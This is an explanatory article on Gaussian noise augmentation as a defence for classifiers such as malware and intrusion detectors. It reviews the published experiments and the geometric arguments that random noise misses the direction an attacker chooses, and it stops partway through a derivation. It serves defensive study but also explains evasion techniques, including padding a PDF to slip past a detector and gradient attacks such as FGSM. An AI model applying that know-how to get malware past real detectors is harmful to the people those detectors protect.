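# Gaussian noise augmentation as a defence against evasion attacks, and what simulated perturbations miss

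## Evasion attacks and training on noisy data

Gaussian noise augmentation is a way to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into classes. The person training it copies the examples, adds small random numbers to the copies, keeps the labels unchanged, and trains on originals and copies together. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the paper on an open-source library of attacks and defences, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe it as a standard technique in computer vision that has also been used to make models more robust against attack. In computer security, the hope is that training on such copies will make detectors of malware, phishing or network intrusions harder to fool.

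In an evasion attack, someone alters an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) gives the everyday example of a spammer who tries to get a message past an unchanged filter by disguising words that spam usually contains or adding words from legitimate mail.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the classifier itself by getting altered or mislabelled examples into its training data. Noise augmentation also changes the training data, but the defender makes the changes, and the aim is to stop evasion attacks, which happen after training.

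### A detector with four features

Suppose a mail gateway checks PDF attachments. A first program turns each file into a feature vector, a short list of numbers, and the detector receives only that list. The vector here has four numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1: the counts of embedded scripts (x₁), attached files (x₂), pages (x₃) and fonts (x₄). Real detectors use far more. The feature space is the set of all possible vectors, and the problem space contains the actual files.

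Training has produced a score, with weights invented for this example:

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 1.1

The detector outputs "harmless" if the score g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. This boundary is flat for a weighted sum like this one and usually curved and folded for a neural network, but in both cases it separates inputs labelled harmless from those labelled malicious.

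A malicious file with the vector (0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2) scores 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 1.1 = 0.6, so the detector catches it. The attacker pads the file with blank pages and unused fonts until the vector becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The score is now −0.1, and the file gets through with its script still in place. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, observe that an adversary who can get malware past a classifier with slight modifications "has entirely defeated the malware classifier".

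With a score of −0.1, the padded file only just evades detection. If the defender lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.2, the detector flags it again, along with some harmless files. Biggio and colleagues therefore model the attacker as pushing the score as low as circumstances allow, so that a small change in the threshold does not expose the file.

### How large a change is

"As far as the circumstances allow" needs a measure. The difference between the altered vector and the original is the perturbation, which for the padded file is δ = (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4). Three measures of its size, called norms, recur throughout the literature:

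- The L0 norm counts the features that changed. Here it is 2. (Strictly it is not a norm in the mathematician's sense, but everyone calls it one.)
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature, here 0.4.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. A second perturbation, (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), moves every feature a little. Its L0 norm is 4, its L2 norm is 0.4 and its L∞ norm is 0.2. It is twice as large as the padding by the L0 norm, but half as large by the L∞ norm.

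A perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make, measured by a stated norm or cost function. A budget is necessary because an attacker who could change everything could give a malicious file the same feature vector as a harmless one. Image researchers choose norms that roughly approximate what a human eye would notice. For security data, Biggio and colleagues instead tie the distance to the attacker's effort. A spammer, for instance, can change only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning.

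### What the attacker knows and computes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the trained model, which for the PDF detector means the four weights and the constant. This is a strong assumption, made to test a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or only a label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector uses but not the weights.

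An attacker without access to the model can also build a surrogate. Biggio and colleagues describe collecting files of the kind the detector handles, submitting them to it, and training a classifier on the files and the labels it returns. The attacker can fully inspect this surrogate, so they use it to compute the perturbation, which they then apply to the real target. This transferred attack depends on the two models making similar mistakes.

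An adaptive attack is designed against the defended model and takes the defence into account. Retraining the PDF detector on noisy copies changes its weights. An attacker who computes a perturbation from the old weights is transferring an attack, while one who computes it from the new weights is attacking the model in use.

The word "targeted" is confusing here because it has two senses. Usually, a targeted attack tries to get a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, uses the clearer terms "error-specific" and "error-generic" evasion. But Biggio and colleagues also call the model under attack the "targeted classifier", and in that sense a targeted attack is one aimed at a particular model. In a detector with two classes, the only wrong label for a malicious file is "harmless",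 so only the second sense is useful for distinguishing attacks. "Aimed at the trained model" is a safer phrase for that sense.

Most attacks in the research literature use optimised perturbations, which are changes to the input in a direction computed to make the classifier err. The computation usually starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model's output disagrees with the correct label and that training is meant to lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. Three attacks are especially common.

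The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by minimising the size of δ plus a constant c times a penalty that stays positive until the classifier errs. FGSM and PGD thus fix the budget and look for the worst error within it, while the Carlini–Wagner attack fixes the error and looks for the cheapest way to get there, trying different values of c as it goes.

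On the PDF detector, FGSM lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the two with negative weights, because the loss for a malicious file rises as its score falls. With ε = 0.2, this gives the second perturbation above, (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the file's score drops from 0.6 to −0.4. Because the detector is linear, no other change within an L∞ budget of 0.2 lowers the score further. A neural network is only approximately linear around any given input, so PGD's repeated steps usually find a perturbation that raises the loss more than FGSM's single step does.

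All three need a gradient, and a decision tree has none because its output jumps from one value to another. *Wild Patterns* mentions running the attack on a differentiable surrogate instead.

### Training on noisy copies

Gaussian noise augmentation doesn't require computing gradients or running an attack. The defender first scales all features to a common range, such as 0 to 1, because the same amount of noise would have little effect on a file size, which can be millions of bytes, but would overwhelm a script count, which may only reach ten. The defender sets the scale from the training data and applies it to every later input.

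The next choice is σ, the standard deviation of the normal distribution from which the noise is drawn. About two thirds of the random values will be smaller than σ in size, and about 95 per cent smaller than 2σ. A tiny σ produces near-duplicates that add almost nothing, while a large one puts some noisy copies of malicious files among the harmless ones, where their labels are misleading. No formula gives the best value, so people usually try several and check the error on data held back from training.

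The defender then adds a separate random value to every feature of every copy. With σ = 0.1, the malicious vector (0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2) might receive the noise (0.05, −0.12, 0.03, −0.08) and become (0.85, 0.28, 0.13, 0.12). The defender can clip values outside the permitted range to its nearest edge. Some copies will describe files that cannot exist, such as a file with 2.4 scripts, and the procedure does not check for them.

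Each noisy copy keeps the label of the original, so a copy of a malicious file counts as malicious, on the assumption that such a small change would not have made the file safe. Finally, the defender trains on the enlarged set with the same learning algorithm as before. Some implementations make the copies once, while others draw fresh noise on each pass through the data. Nicolae and colleagues note that their tool can also add noise to the existing samples without enlarging the set. At prediction time, the detector processes each input once, without added noise, whereas in randomised smoothing the classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

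In a space of n features, the L2 length of a noise vector is typically about σ√n. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.2 for the four-feature detector and 10 for one with 10,000 features. Comparing noise of a given σ with an attack of a given budget is therefore meaningful only if the number of features is stated. The normal distribution also has no upper limit, so σ describes a typical change, whereas a budget sets a maximum.

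Adversarial training also adds altered copies with their correct labels, but it computes each alteration by running an attack such as FGSM or PGD against the current model, and recomputes the copies as the model changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates each step as finding the change within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusting the model to lower the loss on that changed input. Noise augmentation instead lowers the average loss over random changes.

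### Counting the errors

A detector can be wrong in two ways, and the standard measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are malicious inputs labelled malicious, and false negatives (FN) are malicious inputs labelled harmless. True negatives (TN) are harmless inputs labelled harmless, and false positives (FP) are harmless inputs labelled malicious. Then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

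false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose the gateway receives 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The detector misses 40 of those and wrongly blocks 9 of the 900 harmless ones. It classifies 951 files correctly, so its accuracy is 95.1 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a false-negative rate of 40 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues identify the need for very low rates of both kinds of error as a particular difficulty of detection in security. Each malicious file that evades the detector adds one to FN, which raises the false-negative rate.

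The same formulas apply to clean and adversarial test sets. A clean test set contains inputs that the model did not train on and that nobody has altered for the test. An adversarial test set contains such inputs after an attack has changed them. In a realistic adversarial set, only the malicious inputs change, because an attacker gains nothing by disguising a harmless file, so the false-positive rate is the same as on the clean set. If the tester computes the changes using one model and reuses the altered inputs on another, the second model is tested only against a transferred attack. An error rate on an adversarial test set is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the norm, the budget and the model that supplied the gradients.

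Training a detector on noisy copies of its data exposes it to many small random changes, but not to changes chosen to cause an error, as an attacker's are. It is therefore unclear what a detector trained this way can resist.

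## The case that training on noise hardens a classifier against any attack

The most optimistic view is that training on Gaussian noise can harden a classifier against every kind of attack, because random noise does not depend on any particular one. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) make this case in detail in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. They tested the idea on neural networks that classify images, not on malware or intrusion detectors.

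The argument started from the observation that random noise makes a poor attack, because adding small random values to a picture rarely changes the network's answer. The slides for a November 2017 talk, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, include the question "Gaussian noise does not work for attacks, but does it work as a defense?"

### Many directions instead of one

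Zantedeschi and colleagues began their case for noise by criticising a form of adversarial training in which the defender trains a network, attacks it, and retrains it on the results. Each training image usually contributes one altered copy, so the network learns to keep its label in one direction around that image. They argued that flattening the loss in that direction makes it steeper in others, and pointed to an attack that exploits this by taking a small random step away from the image and then applying FGSM from the new position.

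Adding Gaussian noise to a training example produces copies shifted in many random directions. On this view, even an attack nobody has invented yet must shift the input in some direction, and the network has already trained on shifts on all sides of the example.

The complaint applies less to the version of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose perturbations change with the model, so that each example is perturbed in many directions during training. Zantedeschi and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison. The two adversarial training methods they included were training on FGSM examples and virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change that most alters the network's output, without using the correct label.

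Their other premise is that a network can be very confident in its answer in parts of the feature space where it had no training data, and that an attacker can exploit this. They wrote that any random noise explores many directions, but that Gaussian noise also encourages the network to lower its confidence gradually as an input moves away from a known example.

They turned these premises into a training objective:

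min_θ E_(x,y)∼D E_Δx∼N(0,σ²) [ J(θ, x + Δx, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, D for the distribution of the examples, and J for the loss. The inner E averages over all possible Gaussian perturbations of one example, and the outer E averages over examples. The goal of training is to find the θ that minimizes this double average. They suggested setting σ to roughly the largest change that a person would not notice.

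Nobody can compute an average over infinitely many perturbations, so in practice the defender draws N of them for each example:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D (1/N) Σᵢ J(θ, x + Δxᵢ, y)

As the number of noisy copies, N, grows, the average loss over them approaches the true average. Zantedeschi and colleagues showed that the probability of the two differing by t or more is at most exp(−t²N / 2σ²). With ten copies and σ = 0.3, this bound is less than 1 per cent for a difference of 0.3, but 57 per cent for a difference of 0.1. The bound also treats the spread of the noise as if it were the spread of the loss, which is safe only where the loss changes no faster than the input does. It doesn't cover the worst-case loss, which is what an attacker looks for.

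### What the noise does to a decision boundary

The four-feature PDF detector shows why the method might work. The malicious file had a score of 0.6, and the weights were 2, 1, −1 and −1. Noise on every feature shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ√(4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 2.65σ. About 1 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the harmless side of the boundary when σ = 0.1, and about 22 per cent when σ = 0.3. These copies are still labelled "malicious", so each one raises the loss, and training lowers it by moving the boundary away from the file, as far as the harmless files on the other side allow.

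The shortest L2 distance from the file to the boundary is 0.6/√7, or about 0.23. Every evasion attack has to move the file at least that far, however the attacker computes the change. If the boundary is flat, pushing it away from the noisy copies therefore means that even an optimised attack needs a larger change. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because its folded boundary can come very close to an example in a direction that none of the noisy copies took.

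The premise about confidence also holds in part. Suppose a training set has one malicious and one harmless example, 1 unit apart, and the defender makes many noisy copies of each with σ = 0.3. At any point, the confidence that minimises expected loss is the share of copies there that are malicious. That share is 99.6 per cent at the malicious example, 94 per cent a quarter of the way to the harmless one and 50 per cent halfway. Uniform noise would instead produce abrupt steps, with full confidence where only one example's copies reach and 50 per cent where the two sets overlap.

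But on the far side of the malicious example, away from the harmless one, the best confidence keeps rising, because almost every copy there is malicious. The network learns to be less confident in the gap between classes, but because every copy keeps its full label, it doesn't learn to be less confident about inputs merely because they are unfamiliar.

Zantedeschi and colleagues illustrated the smoothing on two artificial two-dimensional datasets, one with a ring of points inside another and one with two interlocking half-moons. For each original point they added one made by either an attack or random noise, and they trained a small network on each enlarged set. Confidence changed most gradually in the network trained with Gaussian noise. However, a few random points are enough to surround an example in two dimensions, whereas a small greyscale image already has 784.

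### The experiments on images

The main experiments used two standard datasets: MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each training image had ten noisy copies, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10, on pixel values between 0 and 1. By the σ√n rule, the typical L2 length of the noise before any clipping is 8.4 for an MNIST image and 2.8 for a CIFAR-10 image.

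They also proposed changing the network's activation function. Most image networks of the time used ReLU, which turns negative signals into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged, so a small error at the input can grow from layer to layer. Their bounded version caps signals at a ceiling, which they set at 1. They trained networks on noisy copies both with and without this ceiling, which isolates the effect of the noise.

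To measure robustness, they took the perturbation that an attack used to change the network's answer, divided its length by the length of the original image, and averaged the result over the images. If an image has length 10 and the perturbation has length 2, that image contributes 0.2. A higher figure means that the attack changed the images more, either because it had to or because it missed a smaller perturbation that would have worked, so the figure depends on both the network and the attack.

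The MNIST experiment applied FGSM in small increments, using gradients from each defended network, until the prediction changed. The noise-trained network with ordinary ReLU had an accuracy of 73.96 per cent and a robustness of 0.440, against 52.07 per cent and 0.202 for the undefended network. Virtual adversarial training had a similar accuracy, 73.32 per cent, but a robustness of only 0.308. Training on FGSM examples gave an accuracy of 56.44 per cent and a robustness of 0.226. Adding the bounded activation to noise training lowered accuracy to 69.56 per cent but raised robustness to 0.471.

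They also found that noise training increased the average distance from an adversarial image to the nearest training image from 3.90 to 10.36, and they argued that such heavily altered images would be easier to spot. The average size of the loss gradient, which shows how sharply the network reacts to small changes, fell from 0.0609 to 0.0244. With the bounded activation it was 0.0753, higher than with no defence, so the smoothing came from the noise.

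These are real gains against an attack on the defended network, but the attack was weak. It was supposed to enlarge the perturbation until the answer changed, yet the undefended network still classified half of the images correctly, presumably because the search reached its limit on those images. A more thorough search would almost certainly have fooled an undefended network far more often, and the 22-point advantage is little evidence of how the noise-trained network would have fared against it.

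Zantedeschi and colleagues then tried five attacks, including three more elaborate ones, DeepFool, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it, looking for the smallest L2 change that crosses it. JSMA alters the most influential pixels one after another. For this comparison they computed every adversarial image on a separate, undefended ResNet (a network in which some connections skip layers), then gave the images to the networks under test. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the undefended network and the one trained on noise with ordinary ReLU.

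| Attack computed on the ResNet | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46 | 98.47 | 51.55 | 59.96 |
| Random step, then FGSM | 40.70 | 80.25 | 57.22 | 71.93 |
| DeepFool | 92.95 | 97.84 | 77.76 | 76.80 |
| JSMA | 97.95 | 98.96 | 76.85 | 76.45 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.10 | 97.87 | 77.79 | 76.61 |

On MNIST, noise training helped against all five attacks. On both datasets, the largest gains came against the attack that begins with a random step, which consists of Gaussian noise like that used in training.

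On CIFAR-10, noise training added 8 points against FGSM but did slightly worse than no defence against DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. Zantedeschi and colleagues wrote that their methods consistently made the CIFAR-10 model more robust than the other defences did. The noise-only version did beat the other defences against all five attacks in the table, but the undefended network did best against three of them.

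Those three deficits are small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points, and probably have little to do with the attacks. The undefended network scored about 77 per cent under all three, far above its 51.55 per cent under FGSM, which suggests that perturbations fitted closely to the ResNet hardly affected another network. The deficits may reflect a small loss of ordinary accuracy, although Zantedeschi and colleagues reported no such loss.

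Transferred attacks are also generally easier to withstand. At the same FGSM budget on MNIST, the undefended network correctly classified 94.46 per cent of adversarial images computed on the ResNet, but 73.88 per cent of those computed on itself. For DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner, the accuracy figures come only from transferred images. Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack directly against a noise-trained network later in 2017.

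### From the paper to the toolbox

Much of the method's appeal is practical. In their talk, Zantedeschi and colleagues compared the demands of each defence. Adversarial training requires training a model, attacking it and retraining it. Feature squeezing, which rounds input values to fewer levels, adds a step for every input at prediction time and reduces performance. Noise augmentation only requires adding noise to the training data, and prediction is as fast as before.

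They described the overhead as almost nothing, which is fair for producing the noisy copies. But ten copies per image make the training set eleven times as large, so training takes about eleven times as long unless the defender makes fewer passes over the data.

The defender can also apply the method just as easily to decision trees, which many malware detectors use, and does not have to guess which attack to prepare for. Nicolae and colleagues, including Zantedeschi and Rawat, list "independence from the attack strategy" as an important advantage in their paper on IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Strictly, this describes how the defender makes the copies, and only tests can show whether the resulting protection is equally independent of the attack.

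The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets developers add Gaussian noise augmentation with a line of code, using the GaussianAugmentation class documented under *art.defences.preprocessor*. By default, the class keeps the original samples, adds one noisy copy of each during training, and leaves inputs unchanged at prediction time. The default σ is 1.0, and the class clips the results only if the user supplies limits.

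These defaults differ a good deal from the settings in the 2017 experiments, which used ten copies and a σ of 0.3 or 0.05. On features scaled from 0 to 1, a σ of 1.0 is as large as the entire range. In the PDF example, it would put about four in ten copies of the malicious file on the harmless side of the boundary. A developer who accepts the defaults has not reproduced the defence that Zantedeschi and colleagues tested.

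Several neighbouring entries in the documentation, including those for feature squeezing and label smoothing, include a reminder to "keep in mind the limitations of defences", but the entry for Gaussian augmentation does not. The omission is probably accidental, though a reader who compares the entries could easily take it for a recommendation.

The toolbox also includes a version of the robustness measure, but Nicolae and colleagues define it as an average over only the inputs on which the attack succeeded. If an attack fails on 90 inputs out of 100 and needs a relative change of 0.2 on the other ten, the result is 0.2, the same as for a network that the attack fools every time with changes of that size. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's success rate.

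### Use in 2025 and 2026

Security researchers still add Gaussian noise to training data, though often for different reasons than in 2017. In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) used it to enlarge a class that was too small. Their network-traffic data had only 29 training examples of infiltration, too few for the generative model that produced artificial examples of the other rare classes, so they used noisy copies (σ = 0.05) to bring the class up to 500. As support, they reported that the copies closely matched the distribution of the real examples, as expected with so little noise.

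Other recent work combines noise in training with randomness at prediction time. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), the researchers trained a smoothed classifier using 15 variants of every file that a first classifier had flagged as malicious. They made each variant by removing a fifth of the feature groups and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), which is not about security detectors, describes adding a little Gaussian noise to test inputs as well. Its stated reasoning is that the noise disrupts a carefully calculated perturbation, while a model trained on noise loses no accuracy on ordinary inputs.

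Two papers on intrusion detection from the University of California, San Diego, come closest to the original claim. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) includes the method, under the name Gaussian Augmenter, among nine defences chosen for their "diverse mechanisms". A second program then picks a defence for each input. The follow-up, *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), uses ten defences, nine attacks and four datasets, and cites the 2017 paper as the source of the Gaussian Augmenter.

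In *SAGE*, noise augmentation was the best single defence on two of the four datasets, both with traffic from industrial devices. *SAGE* scored the defences by macro F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, averaged over all classes. On X-IIoTID, noise training raised the average score under attack from 18.01 to 80.25 per cent. It also lowered the score on unaltered traffic from 98.40 to 93.11 per cent, a serious drawback for a system that mostly handles such traffic. On Edge-IIoTset, the average score under attack rose from 70.56 to 79.65 per cent, with no loss on unaltered traffic. Versions of adversarial training did better on the other two datasets.

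These are large improvements on real security data and the best recent evidence for the method. But the researchers tested every defence on the same altered test sets, one for each attack and strength, so none of the attacks was adapted to the noise training. Even against these fixed sets, the protection was uneven. DeepFool reduced the undefended Edge-IIoTset detector to 1.54 per cent and the noise-trained one to 1.50, while on X-IIoTID the noise-trained detector kept 89.47 per cent under the same attack. Chen and colleagues built their selection program because they had found no single defence that worked best against every attack.

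## The case that random noise misses the direction an attacker chooses

The geometric objection to Gaussian noise is that a space with many features has far too many directions for random sampling to cover. Zantedeschi and colleagues recommended the noise because it shifts each example in many directions, but most of these random changes cancel out in the classifier's score. An attacker can choose a perturbation of the same length whose changes all add up.

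### Cancelling out and adding up

Take a linear detector whose score is w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, plus a constant. Write ‖w‖ for the L2 length of the list of weights. Adding a noise vector ξ changes the score by

w·ξ = w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + wₙξₙ

Each term is zero on average and has variance σ²wᵢ². The noise values are independent, so the variances add up to σ²‖w‖², and the score moves by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, which for a given ‖w‖ does not depend on the number of features.

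An attacker whose perturbation δ is as long as the noise typically is, σ√n, lowers the score most by pointing δ exactly against w. The score then falls by σ√n‖w‖. With n = 100 and σ = 0.1, noise typically moves the score by 0.1‖w‖ and the attack moves it by 1.0‖w‖. A noisy copy would have to fall ten standard deviations from the mean to lower the score as much, which happens about once in 10²³ copies. Even ten million copies per example, let alone the ten used in the 2017 experiments, will not include anything like the attacker's vector.

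Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument for the L∞ norm. FGSM moves a linear detector's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, whereas random changes of +ε or −ε move it by only about ε‖w‖. The ratio is √n when all n weights have the same magnitude, and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. They called zero-mean noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples", partly because many noisy copies are easier to classify than the original. For the PDF detector, half of the noisy copies of the malicious file score higher than the file itself, so training on them corrects the detector less than training on the original would.

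### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry gives an exact relation between a linear detector's errors on noisy copies and its distance from an attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to argue that the closeness of adversarial examples should surprise nobody. The errors of a linear detector fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance d from the input, a noisy copy crosses it only when the noise component pointing straight at the boundary exceeds d. That component is a single normal value with standard deviation σ, so the share of copies that cross is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

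d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For a 1 per cent error rate, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. This matches the result for the PDF detector, which mislabelled about 1 per cent of the copies at this σ and whose boundary was 0.23 from the malicious file.

The distance stays the same as the number of features grows, but the noise gets longer. Ford and colleagues compared three dimensions, where typical noise has length 0.17, with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where it has length 5.54. The table also includes the PDF detector, a network-traffic record with 75 features and the 100-feature example, all with σ = 0.1 and a 1 per cent error rate.

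| Features | Typical noise length | Distance to nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 75 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |

An attacker can fool the image classifier with a change one twenty-fourth as long as random noise of length 5.54, on which the classifier is 99 per cent accurate. Someone who saw only the noise result could easily conclude that the classifier withstands any change of that length, and so overestimate its robustness by a factor of 24. The same test would overestimate robustness by a factor of about four for the traffic record, and not at all for the PDF detector. Security detectors range from a few dozen features to many thousands, so the objection applies to some far more than to others.

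The formula also shows why it is hard to increase the distance by reducing errors at a fixed σ. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to fewer than 2 in a million. Ordinary noise training almost never samples errors that rare, so the model has little left to learn from.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, including on networks trained with noise. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than its error rate in noise implied.

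Single images can depart far from this relationship. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, even though the noise had a typical length of 31.4. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so judging the panda's safety from the poodle errors alone would have overstated it tenfold.

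### What holds for a boundary of any shape

A theorem about the normal distribution, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, extends part of this argument to every classifier. Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of one input that fall in E. Then for any distance ε,

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Setting ε to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side one half. So if fewer than half of the noisy copies are wrong, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same distance as for a half-space. Of all error sets with the same μ, a half-space keeps the typical noisy copy furthest from an error.

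This holds however the defender trained the model. If a noise-trained network still gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an input it gets wrong, regardless of the number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five image networks and found them already close to the theoretical maximum, so reshaping the decision boundary could not have increased them much unless the networks also made fewer errors in noise.

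The theorem concerns the noisy copies, though, and an attacker usually starts from the original. A boundary could curve all the way around the original. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, almost all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original. If the classifier were wrong about every input more than 5.71 away and no others, 1 per cent of the copies would be errors, and the typical copy would be about 0.17 from an error. The original would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 24 times as far as the linear formula predicts.

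The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. An error region could reach almost to the original input in a spike so thin that no noisy copy lands in it, and an attack that follows the gradient might still find it. A low error rate in noise therefore does not prove that any input is safe, even though a high rate proves that noisy inputs are vulnerable.

### Between random and worst-case

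Real attackers often have less freedom than a worst-case attack assumes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an attacker who can change an n-dimensional input only along m randomly chosen directions, but can combine them in whatever way does most damage. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful change is about √(n/m) times the worst-case distance. With m = 1, the attacker needs about √n times the worst-case distance, as with random noise, and with m = n the attack is unrestricted.

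Because of the square root, even a little control over the direction gives an attacker a large advantage over random noise. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the directions needs a change only ten times the minimum, whether the classifier has 3,000 features or 300,000. Random noise would need about 55 times the minimum with 3,000 features and about 550 times with 300,000.

The attacker in the PDF example could add pages and fonts but could not change the scripts or attached files. The shortest successful change has length 0.42 using only pages and fonts, compared with 0.23 using all four features. The ratio is 1.9, higher than the formula's √(4/2) = 1.4, because the two features the attacker cannot change have most of the weight. In security, the features an attacker can change are not a random selection, and a defender who gives them little weight gains more than the formula implies.

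Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the boundary bends gently. They measured bending by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. Ignoring a constant that is close to 1 when m is large, the ball's radius must be at least 5n/m times the distance from the input to the boundary. If the attacker can use 1 per cent of the directions, the radius must be at least 500 times that distance, which is a strict requirement.

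They then tested the prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured ratio of distances by √(n/m), so that a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages lay between 1.04 and 1.10 when m was a hundredth of n, and were closer to 1 when m was a larger share. The boundaries also looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where three classes met. The slices are weaker evidence than the ratios, which test the prediction directly, because a boundary can look flat in one slice and bend sharply in another.

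The gap also depends on how the noise's variance is spread across directions. Ordinary Gaussian augmentation gives every direction the same variance. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived the corresponding ratio for noise with any pattern of variances and correlations. The ratio shrinks as more of the variance lies along the harmful direction w, and if all of it lies there, the noise is about as efficient as an attack. To make such noise, a defender would first have to compute that direction, as adversarial training does.

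### What training on noise optimises

So far the argument has concerned a finished classifier. Noise training changes the classifier, and the loss shows how. For small noise, the loss J at a noisy copy is approximately

J(x + ξ) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂J/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²J/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because each ξᵢ averages zero. In the last term, only the products of a noise value with itself survive, and each of those averages σ²:

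average of J(x + ξ) ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²J/∂xᵢ²

The middle term contains the gradient, which an attacker follows, and it is the one that averaging eliminates. But the gradient returns by another route, as Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed. Suppose that the loss is half the squared error, ½(y(x) − t)², where y is the network's output and t the target. Its second derivative has two parts:

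∂²J/∂xᵢ² = (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The part with (y − t) is awkward, because it can be negative. Bishop's main step was to show that it hardly matters for the network that training is meant to reach. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output at any x is the average target there, apart from a correction of order σ². Individual errors y − t can be large, but their average at that x is only of order σ². Multiplied by the σ² already in front, the awkward part becomes of order σ⁴, which is negligible for small noise. What remains is

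average loss + (σ²/2) × average of ‖∇y‖²

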